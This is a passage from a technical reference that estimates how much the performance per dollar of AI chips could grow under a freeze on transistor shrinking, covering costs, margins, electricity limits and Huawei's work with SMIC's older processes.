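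Design costs favour the largest seller too. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had spent more than $10 billion developing Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $2,100 for each of the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's packaging estimate, or a third of the production cost. A rival that spent as much and sold a million chips would have to recover $10,000 on each. A freeze could narrow this gap, because a design that stays competitive for longer sells more units. At five times the volume, Nvidia's design cost would fall to about $400 a chip, and the rival's to $2,000.

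A freeze that required chipmakers to be licensed could raise margins by keeping new sellers out. SemiAnalysis estimated the H100's margin at above 85% when Nvidia had little competition. If production costs stay the same, raising the margin from 80% to 85% raises the price by a third.

### Experience and paid-off factories

Production itself would get cheaper if factories kept making the same chip on the same process. The next table shows the estimated savings for a B200. In the middle column, the yield of the logic dies rises from 60% to 85%, the top of Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, and the yield of packaging rises from about 79%, which Epoch AI's method implies, to TSMC's 98%. (The 83% worked out earlier also counted the cost of packaging as lost.) In the last column, processing wafers and packaging also cost half as much, as if the factories had paid off their equipment.

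| Part | Today | After experience | Equipment also paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 | $550 |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | $70 | $70 |
| Logic dies | $900 | $640 | $320 |
| Board, power parts, assembly, testing | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | $5,210 | $4,340 |

Jones (2020) found in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is written off. Jones's firm sells cost models to the chip industry. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years and its buildings over ten. Applying the same ratio to packaging is a guess.

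Together the two changes cut the production cost by about a third. With a 40% margin as well, the chip would sell for $7,200, or 4.4 times less than today. That assumes memory prices stay constant, which is doubtful given the shortage described earlier. The rise that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would add more to the cost than experience and paid-off factories save.

Much of the gain from experience may come before a freeze has any effect. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2013) report in *Price and Quality Dispersion in an Offshoring Market* that engineers make most of their yield improvements while still preparing a process for volume production. Similarly, Epoch AI reports that a change to one of the masks had resolved the early yield problem with Blackwell's packaging by late 2024.

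Paid-off equipment lowers prices only if the industry stops growing quickly. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers of AI chips a month at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's sources expect about 100,000 by the end of 2026. At least 85% of that capacity would then be less than three years old, with years of depreciation left. If capacity doubled every two years during a freeze, only 18% of it would be more than five years old at any given time.

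### Did older processes get cheaper?

Customers do not necessarily get the savings. Jones points out that TSMC and other foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) usually keep part of the drop in cost, so they earn higher margins on old processes than on new ones.

Competition between foundries lowered some prices. Byrne and colleagues compared wafers of the same size, process and number of layers, using 6,916 survey responses on purchases from 2004 to 2010, and found that Chinese foundries charged 17% less than Taiwanese ones. The Chinese foundries entered each process at least two years after the Taiwanese leader and began with a large discount, which shrank as the process aged. On the 180 nm process, the gap fell from about $600 a wafer to about $150 over roughly four years. Byrne and colleagues plot only one case in detail, a 90 nm process, where the Taiwanese price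 fell after Chinese foundries entered while the Chinese price stayed flat. They attribute the slow closing of the price gap to the cost of switching foundries. A new set of masks alone cost over $1 million, so customers stayed with their first foundry even when a cheaper one appeared.

Under a freeze, TSMC's process would stop improving, so more of its rivals might catch up. But the direct saving would be small, since a 17% discount on the B200's logic dies is worth about $150.

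Average revenue per wafer fell slowly at firms without the newest processes. eeNews Analog's *TSMC ramps revenue per wafer, other foundries dip* reports declines of 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC between 2014 and 2019. Even SMIC's decline was about 4% a year. These averages mix old and new processes, so they may understate the fall in price for any one process.

Prices for the most advanced processes have risen instead. According to media reports relayed on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, TSMC was raising prices by 5 to 10% in 2026 for processes below 5 nm, some of which had been in production for years. Participants in the forum discussion *Do wafer costs decline as a node matures?*, started by Tanj, gave a plausible explanation. Better yields and paid-off equipment reduce costs, but the running costs of processing a wafer hardly change, and the price depends on demand.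 While AI companies buy everything TSMC can make, it has little reason to charge less.

### Keeping chips for longer

Owners replace working chips partly because newer ones do the same job for less. If a freeze slowed that progress, they could keep chips longer and spread the purchase price over more years. A $32,000 B200 that uses $700 of electricity a year, the same amount as the $30,000 chip in the earlier example, costs $7,100 a year if kept for five years and $3,900 a year if kept for ten. Keeping it for ten years instead of five therefore gives 1.8 times the performance per dollar.

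But the buyer pays at the start, so at 10% interest the gain shrinks to about 1.5-fold. Repairs and failures would reduce it further, and a ten-year-old chip would still fall behind new ones with faster memory or better designs.

### The electricity floor

Electricity makes up about a tenth of the five-year cost of a whole data centre, the same share as for a single chip. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle with 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. Running at full power for five years at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would use $3.9 billion of electricity, 10% of the total.

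The next table, which leaves out interest, shows how that share grows as the chip gets cheaper.

| Case | Price | Years in use | Cost per year with power | Electricity's share | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 at an 80% margin | $32,000 | 5 | $7,100 | 10% | 1 |
| 40% margin | $10,700 | 5 | $2,840 | 25% | 2.5 times |
| 40% margin, mature production | $7,200 | 5 | $2,140 | 33% | 3.3 times |
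| The same, kept for longer | $7,200 | 10 | $1,420 | 49% | 5 times |
| Free chip | $0 | any | $700 | 100% | 10 times |

Because buyers must also pay for power, no cut in chip prices can raise performance per dollar more than tenfold, and the threefold gain from competition shrinks to 2.5-fold. Cheaper chips make it worthwhile to run them more slowly to save energy. The 20% cut in clock rate and voltage described earlier saves about a third of the energy per operation, which would raise the tenfold limit to about 16-fold at best.

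The cost of the rest of the data centre sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI leaves networking, host processors, cooling, power equipment and buildings out of its chip costs. If chips made up half of New Carlisle's $35 billion, cutting their price to a third would raise the site's performance per dollar only 1.4-fold, and free chips would raise it 1.8-fold. These figures are somewhat too low for a long freeze, because some of the other equipment could get cheaper too and buildings outlast chips.

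### More chips at the same price

A freeze on transistor size does not limit how many chips factories make, so total computing power could keep growing even if performance per dollar stood still. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of that growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI's sales data show that buyers spent $22 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Even with no improvement in performance per dollar, the computing power sold each quarter would have grown 2.7-fold over those 21 months.

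Producers can also expand quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. AI chips use only about a tenth of the most advanced logic wafers, so their designers could buy several times as many by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, provided memory and packaging kept pace. Even at constant yearly sales, keeping each chip for ten years instead of five would double the number in use, because that number equals yearly sales multiplied by years of service.

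Power would probably limit this growth before money did. The AI chips sold so far have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Ten times as much computing at the same efficiency would need over 100 gigawatts, as much as about 90 sites the size of New Carlisle. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $70 billion a year, little more than buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, but the power stations would have to be built first.

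## What does Huawei's progress without the newest lithography show?

The Chinese technology company Huawei has worked under something like a node freeze since 2020, though no government has imposed one. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until US sanctions ended the arrangement late that year, and Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process. The densest processes also rely on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls bar their only maker, ASML of the Netherlands, from selling them to China. Huawei has therefore depended on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which uses older machines and remains in the 7 nm generation.

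### Printing finer lines with old machines

SMIC's machines print with deep ultraviolet light, which cannot produce the finest lines of a 7 nm-class process in one exposure. Engineers therefore print a row of ridges, coat the sides of each ridge with a thin film and etch the ridge away, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the procedure leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis and inferred that SMIC uses this method to turn ridges 128 nanometres apart into transistor parts 32 nanometres apart. The extra steps cost money, and each additional exposure raises the risk of a defect (heise online, *Chip lithography*).

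Huawei returned to designing its own flagship phone chips in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on a process called N+2. The chip's predecessor used TSMC's denser 5 nm process. Two years later SMIC moved to N+3 for the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC cut both the height of its standard circuit cells and the spacing of its gates by 9.5%, which raises density by about 22%, or roughly 10% a year. N+3 is still half as dense as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

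Efficiency lagged further behind. The Kirin 9030's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to the process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old.

### Making up for weak chips with more of them

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies in one package. In June 2025 the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones and that it compensated by linking many of them into clusters. Huawei had shown one such cluster that spring, the CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks with 384 Ascend 910C chips and connects them optically as one group. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's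 72-chip rack of the time.

| | CloudMatrix 384 as a multiple of Nvidia's rack |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit rate (300 against 180 quadrillion operations a second) | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| Electricity | 4.1 |

Each Huawei chip does less than a third of the work of a GB200 chip and uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the efficiency gap at 2.3 times. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 7 nm to 5 nm cuts a transistor's power by a factor of about 1.4, so the process explains only part of the difference. Huawei's design, its older memory and the system's 6,912 optical modules probably explain the rest.

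Since electricity is only about a tenth of an Nvidia chip's lifetime cost, using 2.5 times as much would add about 15% to that cost. The 384 chips are the larger expense, and by the earlier reasoning each would have to cost less than a third as much as a GB200 chip for CloudMatrix to deliver more performance per dollar. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity and too little silicon, which would make the trade sensible for Huawei even at a higher cost per operation.

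According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's engineers have also claimed that CloudMatrix produces more tokens per unit of peak speed than Nvidia's chips do when running the language model DeepSeek-R1. Huawei took the measurement itself, on its own software.

CloudMatrix is fair evidence of what 7 nm silicon can do, but it does not show what China could make by itself. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, and these yielded 2.9 million dies. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung was the largest supplier.

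### Folding a chip in two

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip division, presented the company's long-term plan at a circuits conference in Shanghai. She called it "tau scaling", after the symbol for the time constant of a circuit:

τ = R × C,

where R is a wire's resistance and C its capacitance. Both are proportional to length, so halving a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. She argued that smaller transistors had been useful mainly because they shortened such delays, and that designers could shorten them by other means, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

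Her main method is LogicFolding, Huawei's version of the chip folding described earlier, which splits a block of circuitry, such as a processor core, between two dies bonded face to face. The bonding must be very dense, because folding doesn't help a signal that has to travel sideways to reach a free pad. Huawei's copper pads sit 1.5 micrometres apart, while TSMC's closest spacing in 2025 was 6 micrometres. At Huawei's spacing, a square millimetre holds about 440,000 pads, which is consistent with its count of 50 million on a die of about 120 square millimetres. Only 10 to 15% of the pads carry signals.

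He Tingbo promised a phone chip in the autumn with 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. Its fastest core would be 41% more power-efficient, and its clock nearly 13% faster. She expected Huawei to match the transistor density of 1.4 nm-class processes by 2031. Some reports, including Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026), described the target as 1.4 nm performance. That is a much stronger claim, because stacking two layers of slow transistors can match the density of fast ones without making any transistor switch faster.

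Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2026) that "there's little new here" and that Huawei had rebranded advanced packaging. He pointed out that engineers have discussed stacked logic for five decades, and that cost and heat have kept it from being widely used. He also doubted whether China's design software was ready for folded circuits. Huawei's He Tingbo herself named software and heat as unsolved problems.

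### The chip that shipped

Huawei released the chip on schedule. It reached buyers on 12 September 2026 as the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*. A teardown by the Chinese review channel Geekerwan confirmed that the chip consists of two dies bonded metal to metal.

Huawei's LogicFolding design may contain less folded logic than its name suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes a lower die that holds mostly cache and input-output circuits, with the arithmetic on top. AMD's processors with stacked cache use a similar arrangement. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* says that, unlike in AMD's design, most of the major blocks span both dies, and that the connections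 are far denser. Bùi also reports that SMIC made the upper die on its N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2, which neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis had not published their own analyses by early October. Bloomberg reported that the American chip designer Qualcomm would license patents behind LogicFolding, which would suggest that Huawei has something of value, though neither company named the patents.

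Huawei's measurements are more detailed than outside tests, and they help to separate the effect of folding from the effect of extra silicon. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) compares the chip's neural processor, the part that runs AI models, with its flat predecessor at the same 29 trillion operations a second. The new processor used 66% less power, with the clock 63% slower and the voltage down from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Energy varies with capacitance times voltage squared, so the lower voltage alone would cut the energy per operation to (0.55/0.85)² = 42% of its old value, but it fell to 34%. The capacitance charged for each operation must therefore have fallen by about 19%, which is close to the 20% by which Huawei says folding shortens typical wires.

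Most of the saving therefore came from the lower voltage, which was possible because the processor was bigger. It had four large cores instead of one large and two small, so each core could run slowly. Geekerwan found that the processor occupied 150% more silicon across the two dies. Its peak speed is 70 trillion operations a second, 141% more than before, so peak speed per square millimetre of silicon hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. A flat processor with 2.5 times the silicon could have lowered its voltage in much the same way, though it would have taken up more room in a phone.

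The benefit of folding is clearer in the fastest general-purpose core, because designers cannot speed up a single sequence of steps by adding cores. This core matched its predecessor's score on Huawei's own benchmark with 41% less power, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. AI accelerators are much more like the neural processor than like this core.

He reported that the chip ran cooler than its predecessor when doing the same work, but that its main blocks gave off more heat per unit of area at full speed. The signal processor gave off more heat per unit of area even at the same speed as its predecessor, because folding had cut its footprint by 40% but its power by only 25%. Hutcheson's concern about heat therefore applies most to chips that run at full speed all day, as data-centre chips do.

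Geekerwan's tests were broadly favourable, measuring 68 trillion 8-bit operations a second, close to Huawei's figure of 70 trillion. The phone drew about 4.2 watts while running the game *Genshin Impact*, about as efficient as Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to the Vietnamese report *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max và chip Kirin 9050 Pro* by Báo Hà Tĩnh. It compared less favourably in games not written for Huawei's operating system, and the chip still trailed the best from Apple and Qualcomm in standard benchmarks.

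### What transistors per footprint leave out

Foundries quote density per layer, as the number of transistors on one square millimetre of wafer, but Huawei divides the transistors in both dies by the area the stack covers. It also appears to use a more generous formula for counting transistors. Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) quotes chip consultant Wu Zihao, who calculates that the formula inflates the result by 35.7% and that the industry's usual method would give 175 million per square millimetre. The same correction reduces the old chip's figure from 155 million to 114 million, which agrees with Ahmad and Wagner's measurement of N+3.

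| | Flat chip (Kirin 9030 Pro) | Folded chip (Kirin 9050 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered (mm²) | about 142 | about 121 |
| Silicon used (mm²) | about 142 | about 241 |
| Million transistors per mm² covered, Huawei's formula | 155 | 238 |
| Million transistors per mm² covered, usual formula | 114 | 175 |
| Million transistors per mm² of silicon, usual formula | 114 | 88 |

The number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon fell by almost a quarter. If Huawei's figures apply to the whole chip, the company used 70% more silicon to get about 30% more transistors. Part of the drop comes from the lower die's older process, and part from the vertical columns that bring in power and signals, which take up about 8% of that die's usable area. For the cost per transistor to stay level, N+2 wafers would have to cost little more than half as much as N+3 wafers, before counting the cost of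 bonding. So the 55% gain in density shows how much Huawei can fit into a phone, but not much about the price of computing.

Huawei's 2031 density target needs the same correction. Silicon Semiconductor reports a target of more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, while Ahmad and Wagner put it at 295 million. Dividing 400 million by 1.357, to remove Wu's 35.7% increase, gives about 295 million. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, already reaches 460 million in 2026 by Huawei's way of counting layers.

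### Performance per dollar, yield and output

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's B300, using an assumed price for the Huawei chip because no authoritative one is available.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit rate (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Price | $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |
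| Trillion 4-bit operations a second per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The ratio would be 1.7 if Huawei's chip were priced at $10,000, and 5 at $30,000. For text generation, which is limited mostly by memory, the two chips would be equal on paper. Epoch AI expects Huawei to do worse in practice because its software is less mature and keeps fewer of the arithmetic units busy.

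Huawei's 950 also does only about 7% more 16-bit operations per square millimetre than its 910C, even with a denser process, and its total is a third lower. The CloudMatrix figures imply that a 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second on two dies of 665 square millimetres each. The 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 500 trillion 16-bit ones, on two dies of 400 square millimetres each. Much of the design progress was in supporting shorter number formats, which Nvidia had already done.

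Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, but at an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the simple formula given earlier gives a yield of 14% for the 665 mm² dies and 30% for the 400 mm² ones. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does from similar processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three at TSMC.

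The evidence on the folded phone chip's yield conflicts. Caixin reports that He said it was slightly higher than the previous chip's. The Taiwanese report *華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」…分析機構稱是工程挑戰* by udn suggests that the yield of the bonded package may still be low, since Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. Both could be true if He was counting working dies before bonding.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. In performance, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. SMIC could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis calculated that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output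 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, to four times the 950's by late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, when the first folded Ascend is due.

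### How Huawei's position differs from a freeze

Part of Huawei's progress came from improvements to SMIC's process, which a node freeze would forbid. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that two further steps without EUV could raise density from 113 to 138 and then 164 million transistors per square millimetre, with each step harder and more expensive than the last. The two Kirin chips are the cleanest comparison because the denser die in the new one reportedly uses the same process as the old one.

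In other respects Huawei has had less freedom than firms would have under a node freeze. The export controls also restrict memory, design software and manufacturing equipment, and Huawei has had to help build its own software for folded chips. Stockpiles of foreign dies and memory hid some of these limits. In Epoch AI's model they run out during 2026, so output in 2027 will be a better guide to what Huawei can sustain.

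Huawei's prices are also a poor guide to its costs. Heise online reports that advanced chipmaking is profitable for SMIC only because of subsidies. Subsidies make performance per dollar look better than it is, while a high margin on scarce chips would make it look worse, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

The freeze applied only to China, so Huawei could study Nvidia's systems and draw on stacked memory that Korean firms had developed. If everyone had stopped at 7 nm, it would have had no such leaders to follow. A worldwide freeze would instead push TSMC, Nvidia and AMD, which have more money and better equipment, towards the same methods. Necessity seems to have hurried Huawei, whose optical groups are ahead of Nvidia's plans and whose bonding is finer than anything on TSMC's roadmap for stacked dies.

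## How much growth in performance per dollar do the routes add up to?

Under a node freeze, AI hardware could plausibly do about ten times as much work per dollar after ten years as it does now. The gain would be about 1.4-fold if nearly everything went badly and about 40-fold if everything went well. These totals are this reference's own calculations from figures in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested them.

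### Why the gains don't simply multiply

Two routes may remove the same bottleneck. Suppose a program spends half its time waiting for memory. Doubling the bandwidth makes it 1.33 times as fast. But if better memory stacks had already raised bandwidth sixfold, doubling it again by putting logic under the memory would make the program only 8% faster.

A program also speeds up by less than the chip's peak rate does. If arithmetic takes 35% of a program's time, a chip with four times the peak rate runs the program only 1.36 times as fast. Some routes raise cost as well as performance. A second layer of logic on Nvidia's B200 would make that program 1.15 times as fast but raise the cost of buying and running the chip by 4 to 20%, depending on how much margin Nvidia added.

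Multiplying the separate gains can also underestimate the total. Faster memory helps more on a chip whose arithmetic has also sped up, because that chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. The gains therefore have to be calculated together.

### The assumptions

The calculation starts with a B200 that costs $32,000 and uses $3,500 of electricity over five years, or $35,500 in total. It runs a program that spends 35% of its time on arithmetic, 50% waiting for memory and 15% waiting for other chips, roughly midway between the arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy programs used earlier. If arithmetic becomes a times as fast, memory m times and the links between chips c times, then

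gain in performance per dollar = 1 / (0.35/a + 0.50/m + 0.15/c) × ($35,500 ÷ new cost).

| After ten years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed gained by moving to the densest permitted process | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Times the average length of numbers halves | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Arithmetic speed gained from other design changes | none | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Memory bandwidth gained at the same memory cost | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold |
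| Time spent waiting for other chips | unchanged | halved | quartered |
| Cost of producing the chip | $6,400 | $5,210 | $4,340 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 60% | 40% |

If transistors stopped improving at today's best process, the B200's successors could still move beyond its 4 nm process, which is a version of 5 nm. Sankaralingam (2026) puts the gain in density from 5 nm to 3 nm at less than 1.5-fold in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*. The 3 nm transistors also switch slightly faster, so 1.5-fold is a fair guess for the gain in arithmetic speed. The calculation leaves out the more expensive wafers, which would add only about $200 to the production cost.

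Halving the length of the numbers doubles both a and m, because the chip does twice as many operations and fetches half as many bytes. The other design changes add 0, 6 or 12% a year, the range found earlier for repeatable gains. Bandwidth per memory stack has grown more than eightfold per decade, but the price per unit of bandwidth rose between 2023 and 2025, so the table assumes smaller gains in bandwidth per dollar. In the low case, rising memory prices cancel any savings from factories gaining experience.

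Every chip in these cases draws one kilowatt, as the B200 does, so performance per watt has to rise as much as speed, by 4.5-fold in the middle case and 13-fold in the high one. Design changes raised performance per watt about tenfold over the past decade, so the high case is demanding.

In the middle case, arithmetic becomes 1.5 × 2 × 1.8 = 5.4 times as fast, memory 2 × 3 = 6 times and links twice as fast. The running time falls to 0.065 + 0.083 + 0.075 = 0.223 of its old value, so the chip is 4.5 times as fast. Its price falls to about $13,000, and the total cost falls by a factor of 2.1, to $16,500. Performance per dollar therefore rises 9.6-fold.

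### What each route adds alone

The next table gives the gain in performance per dollar if only one route succeeds.

| Route | Low | Middle | High | One-time or repeatable | Years to reach | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest permitted process | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | One-time | 1 to 3 | Good; such chips are on sale |
| Shorter numbers | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | One-time | 2 to 5 | Good down to 4 bits, weak below |
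| Other chip design | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Repeatable, but slow | Spread over ten | Fair; few comparisons on one process |
| Faster stacked memory | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Repeatable | Spread over ten | Good on speed, weak on price |
| Chiplets, packaging and stacking | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Mostly one-time | 1 to 4 | Fair; outside estimates of costs |
| Optical links | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Partly repeatable | 2 to 5 | Fair for switches, vendors' claims for the rest |
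| In-memory and analogue computing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Unclear | 5 to 15 | Weak; prototypes |
| Lower prices | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | One-time | 2 to 10 | Fair on costs, guesswork on margins |

Two of the rows overlap with others, so the totals count each shared gain only once. The gain from packaging comes from ruining fewer chips during assembly, which also lowers the production costs in the price row. In-memory computing and faster memory stacks both shorten the wait for data.

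Multiplying the other six figures in the middle column gives about 8, a little less than the 9.6 from the full calculation. The difference is larger in the high column, 26 against 43, because removing each bottleneck increases the gain from removing the others.

### Ten-year totals against the recent trend

| Gain over ten years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per dollar of chip and electricity | 1.4 | 9.6 | 43 |
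| The same, as growth per year | 3% | 25% | 46% |
| Work per dollar spent on the whole data centre | 1.4 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Peak performance per dollar, measured as Epoch AI does | 1.5 | 6.6 | 21 |

The third row adds $32,000 per chip for buildings, cooling, networks and other equipment, based on the earlier assumption that chips make up half of a site's cost. It also assumes that this spending stays the same.

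The last row is the fairest comparison with Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year, which compounds to 54-fold over ten years. By that measure, which excludes shorter numbers and waiting time, the middle case yields about an eighth as much as the trend. The high case reaches only the bottom of Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 22-fold to 160-fold. The middle case yields about half as much as the older trend of about 30% a year, or 14-fold per decade, and the high case exceeds that trend.

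The recent trend may not be a reliable baseline, though. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is again 49% a year over nine years, but it includes a one-time, nearly sixfold jump from tensor cores. Without that jump, the rate would be about 22% a year, so growth would probably slow somewhat even without a freeze.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) extrapolated growth in performance per dollar of about 27% a year to a 38-fold gain over fifteen years, or 11-fold over ten. It assumed that hardware would keep improving at its usual pace, though it noted that the price per transistor had risen from Nvidia's A100 to its H100. Few forecasts for AI chips assume an end to shrinking. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's 2019 projection, described earlier, does, but it assumed that 5 nm would be the last process.

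### Physical limits

Estimates based on physics are much larger. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that chip technology could still improve roughly a millionfold. They call the paper a rough research note. Their estimate is in operations per joule, so it doesn't directly show how much computing a dollar could buy.

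About two of the six orders of magnitude are possible with today's technology, based on an estimate by Epoch researchers that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient. The rest depends on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, since two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, with a little extra for intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips today manage about 10¹³, which is about three million times fewer, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

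Most of that gap is in the transistor. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), one of today's most advanced transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) each time it switches. That is about 12,000 times Landauer's minimum, so closing roughly four of the 6.5 orders of magnitude would require a very different switch. A freeze on density would allow such a switch if it took up as much space as today's transistors, but nobody sells one. The remaining factor of 250 would have to come from switching fewer transistors per operation and moving data less. The assumption of ten erasures also looks optimistic, because ordinary logic circuits throw away many intermediate results.

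The 200-fold estimate for conventional chips comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They add up the energy used by transistors and by wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The typical limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, based on many random combinations of values drawn from a range for each quantity. The energy per operation should rise with the square of the number of bits, so the limit on 16-bit numbers would be 2.9 × 10¹⁴, 207 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. The estimate leaves out the energy of fetching data from separate memory chips, and it does not apply to analogue, optical or in-memory computing.

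Improving only some of these quantities requires smaller transistors. Designers can reduce the number of switches by removing overhead, chipmakers can lower the capacitance of the wires with better insulation, and both can lower the voltage. Wire length depends on how closely transistors are packed. Ho and colleagues estimate that there are about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor today and that there could be 12.5 to 190 in the future. The energy per switch also depends partly on transistor size.

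Freezing transistor size greatly lowers the limit on efficiency. Putting the midpoint of each range into the formula gives a limit of about 400 times the H100's efficiency, compared with 207 times from the random draws. If the wires stay at 240 nanometres and each transistor still takes 40 attojoules at 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives only about 25 times. That assumes the chip runs at about 0.24 volts, where transistors switch very slowly, so it would need far more of them. At 0.6 volts, which Ho and colleagues take from an industry forecast for 2037, the limit with frozen transistors is about four times the H100's efficiency.

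If chips kept improving at the 40% a year that Rahman measured, they would use up a 25-fold margin in under ten years, counting from the H100 in 2022. Shorter number formats and less data movement would add some room for improvement.

### The case for a low total

Most of the middle total comes from gains that happen only once. Without two of these, lower prices and shorter numbers, the total falls from 9.6-fold to 2.7-fold. The one-time gains would not recur in the second decade. If the repeatable gains continued at the same pace and links doubled in speed once more, performance per dollar would rise only 2.2-fold in those ten years, or 8% a year.

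Prices might never fall. Creative Strategies, a firm of industry analysts, says in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that buyers have already claimed most of the supply of high-bandwidth memory into 2028. It expects gross margins on AI chips to stay in the mid-70s, because customers who make money from scarce chips have little reason to haggle. It also thinks the newest processes are becoming a premium product instead of a way to cut costs.

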